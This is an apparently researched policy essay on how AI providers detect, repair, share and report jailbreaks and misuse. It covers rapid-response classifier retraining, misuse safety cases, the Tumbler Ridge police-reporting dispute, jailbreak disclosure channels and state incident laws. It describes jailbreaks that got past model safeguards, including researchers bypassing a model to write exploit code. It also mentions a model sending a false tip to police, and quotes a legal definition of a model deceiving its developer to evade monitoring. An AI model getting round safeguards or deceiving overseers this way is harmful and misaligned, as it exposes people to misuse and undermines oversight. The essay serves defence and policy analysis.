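Most of these remedies leave the model's underlying ability in place. In *After Cheap Discovery*, an essay on software security, Sistany (2026) counts a flaw as fixed only when it is gone from the product, and treats anything less as a decision to ship with the flaw. By that standard, bans and classifiers don't fix a model that can still give the harmful answer. The provider has to maintain them for as long as the model is in use, and they don't protect anyone if someone steals the weights.

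### Retraining a classifier from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) proposed fast repair as a defence in its own right, because attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release. It suggested that providers watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing only a few examples of one, block the whole family it belongs to.

The method starts with a single successful attack. A language model summarises the attack's strategy, then writes 1,000 imitations aimed at various harmful requests. Engineers train the input classifier on these imitations and on harmless queries. The classifier checks each request before it reaches the main model, and engineers adjust its cutoff so that it refuses about as often as before.

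Peng and colleagues tried this on six families of attack against GPT-4o and two small downloadable models. The harmful requests in the test differed from those in the training data, and the test also included an unseen variant of each family, such as hiding a request in a different code. After the classifier had trained on one example per family, attacks of the same type succeeded 99.6% less often and the unseen variants 93.6% less often. In the example of 40 misuses a day, those reductions would leave about 5 misuses over 30 days if the attacks were of the same type, and about 77 if they were unseen variants.

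Training on the imitations accounted for much of the drop in successful attacks. When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the imitations. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules to block the attacks. These rules worked well against the same type of attack but much less well against unseen variants, so they are better as a stopgap than as a lasting fix.

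The retrained classifier refused harmless queries only slightly more often than before. But those queries came from a version of WildChat filtered for inappropriate content, so few of them probably resembled a nurse's question about overdoses or a security researcher's question about malware. Refusals of such requests could rise more. Peng and colleagues also suspect that the increase was small partly because the classifier learned what ordinary WildChat queries look like.

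The main limitation is that Peng and colleagues assume the provider will notice the attack, because later analysis can identify harmful answers after users have received them. In the example with 15 days of exposure, their method would shorten the three days of repair but not the ten days of detection. The researchers also chose the unseen variants beforehand, so no attacker was studying the new classifier for weak points.

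Anthropic has since deployed stronger classifiers than the one in this experiment, but its bounty results measure how hard those classifiers are to defeat, not how quickly the company can repair them. Peng and colleagues say rapid response suits misuse in which each success does limited damage, but may be inadequate if a single answer could cause a disaster.

### Checking that the fix works

Before engineers release a fix, testers should repeat the original attack, try variants kept out of the training data, and send harmless requests close to the forbidden subject. They should run these tests on every route to the model, because a new classifier might protect the chat application but not the API.

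Testers need many attempts to confirm a large drop in an attack's success rate. If an attack used to work 40% of the time, a fifteenfold reduction would lower that rate to 2.7%. Testers would need to see the attack fail in about 110 independent attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below that level, and the result would cover only the variants they tried.

Automated tests of a fix can finish within hours, while people trying to defeat it may need days. A provider can release the fix after the automated tests while testers keep attacking it, but the fix may wrongly refuse some legitimate users before anyone corrects it. Releasing it to a small share of users first limits those mistakes but leaves the remaining users able to continue the misuse, so a gradual release makes more sense for fixes against spam than for fixes against weapons development.

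If recorded misuse falls to zero after a fix is released, the fix may have worked, or the monitoring may have failed. A provider that uses the same classifier to block attacks and to count successful ones will miss every attack that gets past it. To tell the difference, staff can plant test attacks in the traffic or count successful attacks with a separate system. They should also keep the original attack as a permanent test, since a later model update could bring the weakness back.

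### A safety case with a deadline

How quickly a developer needs to deploy a fix depends on how long attackers take to cause harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects the two using a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of effort.

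The developer first measures how much work the safeguards create for an attacker. Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. When it would have banned a tester, the developer tells them and adds time to their score instead, because constant bans would leave testers little time to look for jailbreaks. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

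An uplift model then converts the curves into an estimate of harm:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average covers attackers who give up at different times. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no AI assistant. Safeguards reduce the chance of success by using up the attacker's time:

P_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = P_unguarded(r/Q)

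Here r is the number of requests the attacker needs answered, Q is the number they would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the number of days they spend evading safeguards to get those r requests answered. If 100 requests would take 20 days without safeguards and evasion adds 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days in total.

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and three quarters of the attackers give up after 20 days and the rest after 60. With invented success rates, the model gives these results:

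| | Success within 20 days | Success within 60 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 1% | 4% | 0.35 |
| Guarded assistant | 2% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Unguarded assistant | 10% | 30% | 3.00 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.45 successful attacks a year, compared with 2.65 for the unguarded one. The developer multiplies the number of added attacks by the damage per attack and compares the result with its limit. Clymer and colleagues' formula for the risk without AI uses the unguarded assistant's success rate, apparently by mistake. Anyone who copied it would get 0.80 minus 3.00 and conclude that releasing the model prevents about two attacks a year.

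The developer repeats these tests after release and updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours. The training data includes jailbreaks that its output classifiers catch, that people post online, or that testers report for a bounty. If the model forecasts that risk will cross the limit, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access before it does. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary. In their example simulation, risk takes three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month looks short enough.

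The weakest premise is that the developer will find out in time. The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month deadline starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk. If detection takes more than about two months, the developer can meet its deadline and still act too late. Clymer and colleagues have the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, which should reveal those that people share or sell but won't reveal one that a group keeps to itself. Even well-paid testers in Anthropic's bounty programme missed a universal jailbreak that outside experts found.

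The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. In the example above, if the safeguards failed completely, the rate would rise from 0.8 successes a year to 3. If publicity also doubled the number of attempts, the rate would reach 6, and the risk would probably cross the limit sooner than the simulation predicts. Expert judgement is the only evidence for many of the model's inputs, and experts did poorly at predicting the results of the laboratory trial on novices.

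Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly. The intruder who used a stolen login token to take control of a victim's cloud systems in three hours would have finished long before the next daily update. The safety case is more convincing for slow projects such as making a biological weapon.

### Delays on record

Real delays can be far longer than a day. Anthropic's October 2026 review of unintended actions by its models includes a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. This was an accident, not misuse. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, even though the model was in the company's own evaluations or internal use. A delay that long would use up all the time for detection in Clymer and colleagues' simulation.

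Software security has much better data. Sistany cites figures from the telecommunications company Verizon on a US government catalogue of software flaws that attackers have already exploited. In 2025, organisations fully repaired 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that nobody had begun to repair rose from 12% to 16%.

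In the same research, the security company Qualys found that the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days while the workload grew by 78%. The median hides the problem because teams closed the flaws they reached about as fast as before but reached a smaller share of the total. An AI provider that published only its median time to fix could look equally steady while its backlog grew, so it should also publish the share of confirmed cases that remain open.

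### Is finding flaws now outpacing fixing them?

The figures for 2025 show that many organisations were already falling behind on fixes when finding flaws became much easier. The figures predate Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, so they aren't evidence that AI caused the backlog.

A well-staffed developer can still fix flaws quickly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026. Mythos had identified 271 bugs for one version of Firefox. Mozilla had software for removing duplicate reports, testing patches and preparing releases. Volunteers who maintain a small open-source program may receive as many reports per person but have no such software.

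Pesoli and colleagues' cost model shows why checking and repair become the bottleneck when discovery is cheap. As an invented example, suppose AI produces 1,000 reports at $5 each, and checking each one takes an hour at $100. If 100 turn out to be real and each takes ten hours to repair and release at the same hourly rate, the total is $205,000, or $2,050 per repaired flaw. Making the AI free would save only $50 per repaired flaw, while halving the time spent on checking would save $500.

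AI may also make repairs cheaper. Sistany reports that recent research systems produce plausible patches for more than 80% of flaws in some tests. Those tests use flaws that someone has already located and can reproduce, which are the easiest to repair. Developers must also check that a patch breaks nothing else, adapt it to older versions and wait for customers to install it. Sistany argues that these steps limit how quickly flaws get fixed, but knows of no published cost breakdown that would settle the question.

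AI providers that run a model on their own servers don't have to wait for customers to install a fix, but they need to guard their lists of unrepaired jailbreaks. Sistany points out that a company's record of confirmed, unfixed flaws is more useful to an attacker than its source code, because the attacker doesn't have to search for the flaws.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. DW reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for this.

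In a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the sequence of events (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered both banning it and reporting it to the police. They banned it in June 2025 but didn't report it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

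The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. Banning someone who poses a threat of violence takes away one of their tools, but it may also end the provider's best way to see what they are planning.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Reviewers no longer expect a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack, and under the new rules the company would have reported the account. Applying those rules to old bans might have identified the account in time, but the letter doesn't date each change precisely enough to show whether they were in place before the attack. Canada's AI minister said afterwards that OpenAI would re-examine old cases, but according to BetaKit's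 *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company didn't specifically confirm this. Providers should routinely re-examine old cases when they change a threshold, because otherwise the new rule protects people only from users they flag later.

The lawsuits dispute OpenAI's account of what its staff knew. British Columbia and the local school board sued the company and Altman in September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has tested the claims or ever held that an AI company has a duty to warn the police. McQue (2026), in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*, describes later court filings that quote the attacker's chats and allege that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings. If the allegations are true, the problem was both the company's threshold and how the company applied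 it.

Outsiders have struggled to check this. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The company also went to court to challenge an order for documents from the province's privacy commissioner (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In a separate dispute, it lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

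### When to alert the police

The case for reporting more users is that the provider may be the only one who has seen the warning signs, and that people planning violence rarely set out a complete plan. OpenAI's figures offer some support. The company received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, and made more than 200 reports to the police in the third quarter alone. The figures cover different periods and perhaps different kinds of case, but they suggest that OpenAI often learns of a danger before the authorities ask.

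*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues against lowering the threshold for reporting users to police. With a lower threshold, police may investigate people who have done nothing wrong, and companies would have a reason to watch their users more closely. A duty to report would also be hard to limit to chatbots, since technology companies also handle people's emails, text messages and stored documents. Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He wants companies to publish their criteria and the number of reports they make each year, and he wants the government to set uniform rules if the companies' thresholds prove too strict.

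Much of the disagreement arises because attackers are rare. Suppose 20 of a provider's 100 million users are planning an attack (again, all the numbers are invented).

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported | 10 | 18 |
| Harmless users reported | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 9% | 0.2% |

The loose threshold identifies eight more attackers and exposes 9,900 more harmless people to the police. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the police respond. The harm to an innocent user may be small if officers can quietly check for earlier threats and access to weapons, but it could be grave if they arrive armed at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. With ten thousand reports to review, the police might also miss the 18 about actual attackers.

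A provider can reduce the conflict by improving its judgement before it lowers the threshold. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts assess difficult cases, and O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police to speed up urgent reports. In less certain cases, the company can direct the user to local help, and in April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted person it could contact. These steps suit someone in distress better than someone who is determined to kill and is hiding it.

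Readers can't tell from the total of more than 200 reports whether OpenAI has set its threshold well. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027. The most useful additions would be the number of cases reviewers considered, how long they took to decide, how many reports the police judged credible, and how many dismissed cases later ended in violence.

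## Sharing warnings between companies, researchers and the public

When one company stops a misuse, the people behind it can move to another company's model, and the jailbreak they used may still work there. Other companies, researchers and possible victims therefore need a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out how sharing such warnings differs from incident reporting and incident response. (The Forum is a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.)

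| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, often before any harm | After a defined event, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all the participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning from one another and preventing harm | Keeping authorities informed | Containing and repairing the damage |

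The Forum expects companies to limit what they share if warning a rival also creates a legal duty to notify a regulator. A company that finds a jailbreak nobody has used yet can warn its rivals the same day if it has no such duty. With the duty, its lawyers would want to review the warning first and might advise against sending it. The Forum also warns that regulators could overlook serious cases if the law required a report of every near miss. A regulator that receives a report may also have nobody who can act on it.

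The Forum represents companies that would have to obey such laws, so it has an interest in keeping them narrow. Its argument about incentives is plausible, but it offers no evidence of how much legal duties have reduced sharing. Lawmakers could also fix the problem by stating that a warning to another company doesn't in itself trigger a duty to report.

### What the largest companies share

In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share warnings. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

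- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

Members may use what they learn only for nine purposes related to safety and security, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company that learned of a rival model's dangerous new ability could test its own model for the same ability, but couldn't use the information to plan a competing product.

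The agreement is deliberately narrow because the Forum wants to bring together the people who build defences against the most severe risks. This makes it less useful for some new kinds of misuse. For example, a new kind of fraud run through ordinary accounts, using harmless-looking requests that need no jailbreak, would fit none of the three categories. Companies do sometimes share leads of this kind, as when OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the propaganda operator in Kenya, but the agreement doesn't clearly cover them.

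Little is known about the results of this sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking requests that could be either harmful or legitimate. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither statement, nor the Forum's later announcement of a system for rating jailbreaks, gives the number of warnings members had sent, how quickly they arrived or how many led to a fix. The Forum could publish these figures without revealing any jailbreak.

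Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who copied their models by collecting the models' answers. This is some outside evidence that members use the Forum. But each company had a strong business reason to take part, so we can learn little from this case about how readily they share a warning that mainly benefits a rival or the public.

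Competition law is another obstacle, since it limits what rivals may agree on. A discussion of a dangerous model could easily turn to release dates or prices. The Forum worked for about a year with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope of the agreement and the legal protections it needed. The short lists of topics and permitted uses help keep the exchange away from commercial matters. Model copying is harder to separate from commercial interests, because preventing it also protects the members' market position.

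### Who is left out

The Forum's members listed in May 2026 did not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose downloadable models anyone can run without monitoring, were not listed either. The Forum plans to try sharing warnings with other leading AI companies and is exploring ways to share them with governments. For now, a jailbreak that all six members have blocked may still work on models from companies that never received the warning.

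President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a wider exchange, through a center that would share warnings about AI security among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would be the first such center devoted to a technology instead of an industry. But in February 2026, officials and companies were still discussing it, and a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

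A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The order doesn't task the clearinghouse with collecting warnings about misuse of AI models.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill introduced by US Senator Mark Warner, would come closer. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could voluntarily report confirmed or suspected incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would protect the confidentiality of those affected. The bill counts an event as an incident if it materially increases the risk of harm, so a near miss could qualify. The institute would have a year after the bill became law to set up the reporting system.

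### How an outside researcher reports a flaw

People outside a company find many of the flaws in its products. In software security, the usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company privately and agrees not to publish for a limited period, often a few months, while the company prepares a fix. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has accepted reports since 1988, can notify all of them and agree on a common date for publication.

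Reporting a flaw in an AI product can be difficult. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the flaw-reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 36% of the companies had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that did address AI flaws usually accepted reports of stolen data or copied models, but rarely of jailbreaks. The paper also compared the policies with 320 public incidents and found that most incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies dealt mainly with technical flaws.

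Large developers also differ in the routes they give outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the routes open in August 2026. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several of these companies.

| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | For weapons, a bounty programme that selects its testers and requires secrecy. For hacking with Fable 5, an unpaid channel open to anyone |
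| OpenAI | A bounty programme that selects its testers and requires secrecy |
| Google | Feedback and legal-complaint forms in the product, with no place to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI | An email address |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its programme for reporting flaws |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One possible reason for such silence is fear of liability, because a written record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone suing it. The Forum's worry about legal duties is similar, except that here the company may avoid receiving a warning rather than sending one.

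A report also has to contain the information the recipient needs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. A useful report identifies the model and its version and describes how the researcher accessed it. It includes where the researcher accessed it from, because local laws vary. It also explains how to reproduce the problem, what harm could follow and to whom. Recipients also want to know whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how urgently they must act, but only two of the 12 systems included a question about it. The number of questions ranged from seven to 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

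Researchers may commit a crime just by possessing or submitting some kinds of evidence, such as sexual images of children produced by an image model. Most of the systems gave no guidance about this. A researcher who encounters such images should stop and contact the authorities that handle them instead of attaching them to a report.

### Permission to test

Looking for a jailbreak usually means asking for something the company's rules forbid, so an honest tester risks losing an account or being sued. Some companies offer ordinary security researchers a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it may not protect people who look for jailbreaks, which many programmes exclude.

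In March 2025, more than 30 researchers, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed that AI companies support a scheme for finding and reporting flaws in their models. The scheme would give outsiders permission to probe the models and a way to disclose flaws publicly, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

Companies have adopted only parts of this. Anthropic's channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks requires no secrecy agreement, lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing, and allows them to warn other companies about the same flaw. It opened after the US government restricted Fable 5, and in August it covered only that model. In Anthropic's programme for weapons jailbreaks, testers need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want secrecy agreements to cover harmful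 answers and full prompts, but to let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

### One flaw, several companies

Jailbreaks often work on more than one company's model, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a researcher who finds one has to warn each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Secrecy agreements may also prevent a tester who has reported a jailbreak to one company from telling the others.

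Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to replace those forms with one. Researchers first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, and a researcher can fill in up to 30. The software then suggests recipients and produces a machine-readable report.

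The flaw-reporting system that Zhu and colleagues released in July 2026 was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Experts had tried early versions on real flaws, which led to changes in the reporting form, but nobody had measured whether the system shortened the time to a fix. Majumdar and colleagues describe another way to route reports, in which companies and agencies subscribe to labels and receive the reports that carry them. For example, Meta could receive every report that mentions one of its Llama models, and a government agency could receive every report about hacking.

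Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports year-round, grade them by a common standard, tell every affected company at once, and publish how long each took to fix its model. The clearinghouse would hold a dangerous collection of reports on unfixed flaws. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by storing nothing unless the researcher sends the report, though each recipient then has a copy to protect.

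### A warning that took a model offline

A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen when nobody has agreed how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of the findings and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the last of the controls on 30 June.

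Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), an outside security specialist, Katie Moussouris, saw a copy of the findings and thought the prompts supported defensive work. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also caused harmless programming requests to be refused more often.

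Amazon and Anthropic belong to the Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't explain in its account how the report reached the government or whether the companies had first discussed it through the Forum. Even a quick private warning might not have prevented the shutdown, because officials had no common scale for judging what Amazon had found.

Anthropic then drafted such a scale with several partners. The scale scores a hacking jailbreak on how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily attackers can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can learn the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools has a severity of zero. By that rule, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored very low, if Anthropic's tests were right.

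The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a later version with similar criteria. The public can comment on it until 21 December 2026. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The framework doesn't cover biology, fraud or propaganda.

### Public collections of incidents

Researchers without access to companies' private exchanges rely on public collections of incidents. Three of the best known are closely connected.

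| Collection | Source of cases | How it sorts them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News stories and submissions from the public | People review each incident and add labels from several classification schemes |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Mainly news stories | The OECD's own categories of harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Reports in the AI Incident Database | Language models apply five classification schemes |

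The MIT tracker adds analysis but no new cases. The other two trackers often record the same events. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 news articles from three collections without removing such duplicates, so one incident could appear several times.

These collections are too slow to warn of a fast-moving misuse. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that a report can take days, weeks or months to enter a database. There seems to be no documented case of one revealing a new misuse before journalists, victims or a company did, which is unsurprising because most entries begin with a published story. A collection might still reveal a pattern that nobody had noticed in the separate stories, such as the same fraud appearing in several countries. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the entries mostly contain general information. This is enough to follow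 broad trends, but an engineer repairing a safeguard usually needs the prompts, the model version and the sequence of events.

### Can models sort the incidents?

As the number of incidents grows, people can't classify them all by hand. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of eight language models on ten incidents. Two people with backgrounds in AI research classified the same incidents separately, then agreed on a final classification for each.

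The two people often disagreed. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. With the original instructions, several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on three of the five schemes. The AI Act was much harder for the models, and four of the eight did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five schemes. It gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the least consistent model, Haiku 4.5.

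The comparison favors the models, because the researchers compared the two people with each other but compared each model with the answer those people had agreed on. Suppose each person and the model are right 80% of the time, their errors are independent and never match, and the agreed answer is always right. The two people will agree 64% of the time, while the model will match the agreed answer 80% of the time, even though it is no more accurate than either person.

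The sample also had only ten incidents, so on three of the schemes, changing one answer moves the simple agreement rate by ten percentage points. The researchers improved the instructions using the same incidents they reported results on, so Opus 4.6 may do worse on others. They plan a larger study that sets some incidents aside for checking.

Even a perfect classifier would have to put a new kind of misuse into one of the tracker's 24 detailed categories. Staff looking for new kinds of misuse could start with the cases that get different labels from different models or from repeated runs of the same model, though some of these will just be badly written reports.

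### Why counts don't measure rates

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and keep a record. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident.

Differences at each stage multiply. Suppose that 1,000 celebrity deepfakes and 1,000 AI-written romance scams occur in a year. If each deepfake has a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, about 531 will enter the database. If each scam has only a 50% chance, because many victims never learn that AI wrote the messages or are too ashamed to report the scam, about 16 will. The deepfakes would seem about 33 times as common as the scams.

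Trends are just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting probably has the larger effect. Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic depend partly on how much each company invests in detection.

Comparisons between companies have similar problems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases over-represent large English-speaking companies. Its records link OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its main sample except Alphabet. This doesn't mean OpenAI's models are more dangerous, because the company has an enormous number of users and gets a lot of news coverage. Measuring the rate of harm would require the number of uses, the number of recorded harms and a good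 estimate of how many harms go unrecorded.

### When a warning teaches the misuse

A published warning can protect victims and pressure a slow company, but people who had never thought of the misuse can also learn it from the warning. Anthropic's severity scale accounts for this by scoring how easily attackers can learn a jailbreak. One that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero, while one that is already public gets the maximum.

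Suppose a few criminals use a jailbreak five times a day, and publishing it would raise this to 50 (again, the numbers are invented). The outcome depends on how the company responds.

| Choice | Days until the fix | Misuses before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Private report, prompt response | 10 | 50 |
| Private report, company ignores it for months | 90 | 450 |
| Immediate publication, emergency repair | 3 | 150 |

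A private report is best if the company acts on it, but publication is better than months of neglect. In coordinated disclosure, researchers report the flaw privately and set a deadline for publishing it, which gives the company a reason to hurry. But if a second company's model had the same flaw and took 30 days to repair, publication could lead to 1,500 misuses of that model. The right date therefore depends on the slowest affected company that is making a serious effort. If a jailbreak helps with biological weapons, a single successful use could do more harm than everything in the table, so researchers have good reason to withhold the working prompt even after a fix.

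Secrecy is less effective when attackers teach one another, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Governments and users also can't judge the risk from a model if they never hear that its safeguards failed. Researchers can avoid much of the danger of publishing by leaving out the prompts and answers while still reporting which model failed, how serious the failure was and how long the repair took. The Forum plans to share some tools only through restricted channels because it considers them too sensitive to publish.

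Warnings about fraud should usually be shared more openly, because the criminals already know the method and their next victims, whom no private network can reach, need to recognise it. For example, people who had already lost money could learn from the FBI's warning about the false lawyers that an offer to recover it might be another scam. A useful public warning describes what the victim will see and leaves out how the criminals got the model to help.

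Waiting for a fix may not help when a model is downloadable. A researcher can warn the developer, the websites that host the model and the organisations likely to be attacked. Publishing the full method would help other developers avoid the flaw in future models, but it would also give attackers instructions that keep working on every copy already downloaded.

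## Reporting serious incidents to governments

Companies choose whether to warn one another about misuse, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, but some laws require them to report serious incidents to a government. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that, as of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea required this for general-purpose AI. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that closely follow California's. The laws differ most in how much harm must occur before a company has to report it. The three American states set that threshold so high that companies would have to report almost none of the misuse they have made public.

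### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's reporting duty is in force. All three laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

The three laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

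- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

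A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

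New York and Illinois copied these definitions but shortened the deadline and raised the penalty for repeat violations (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
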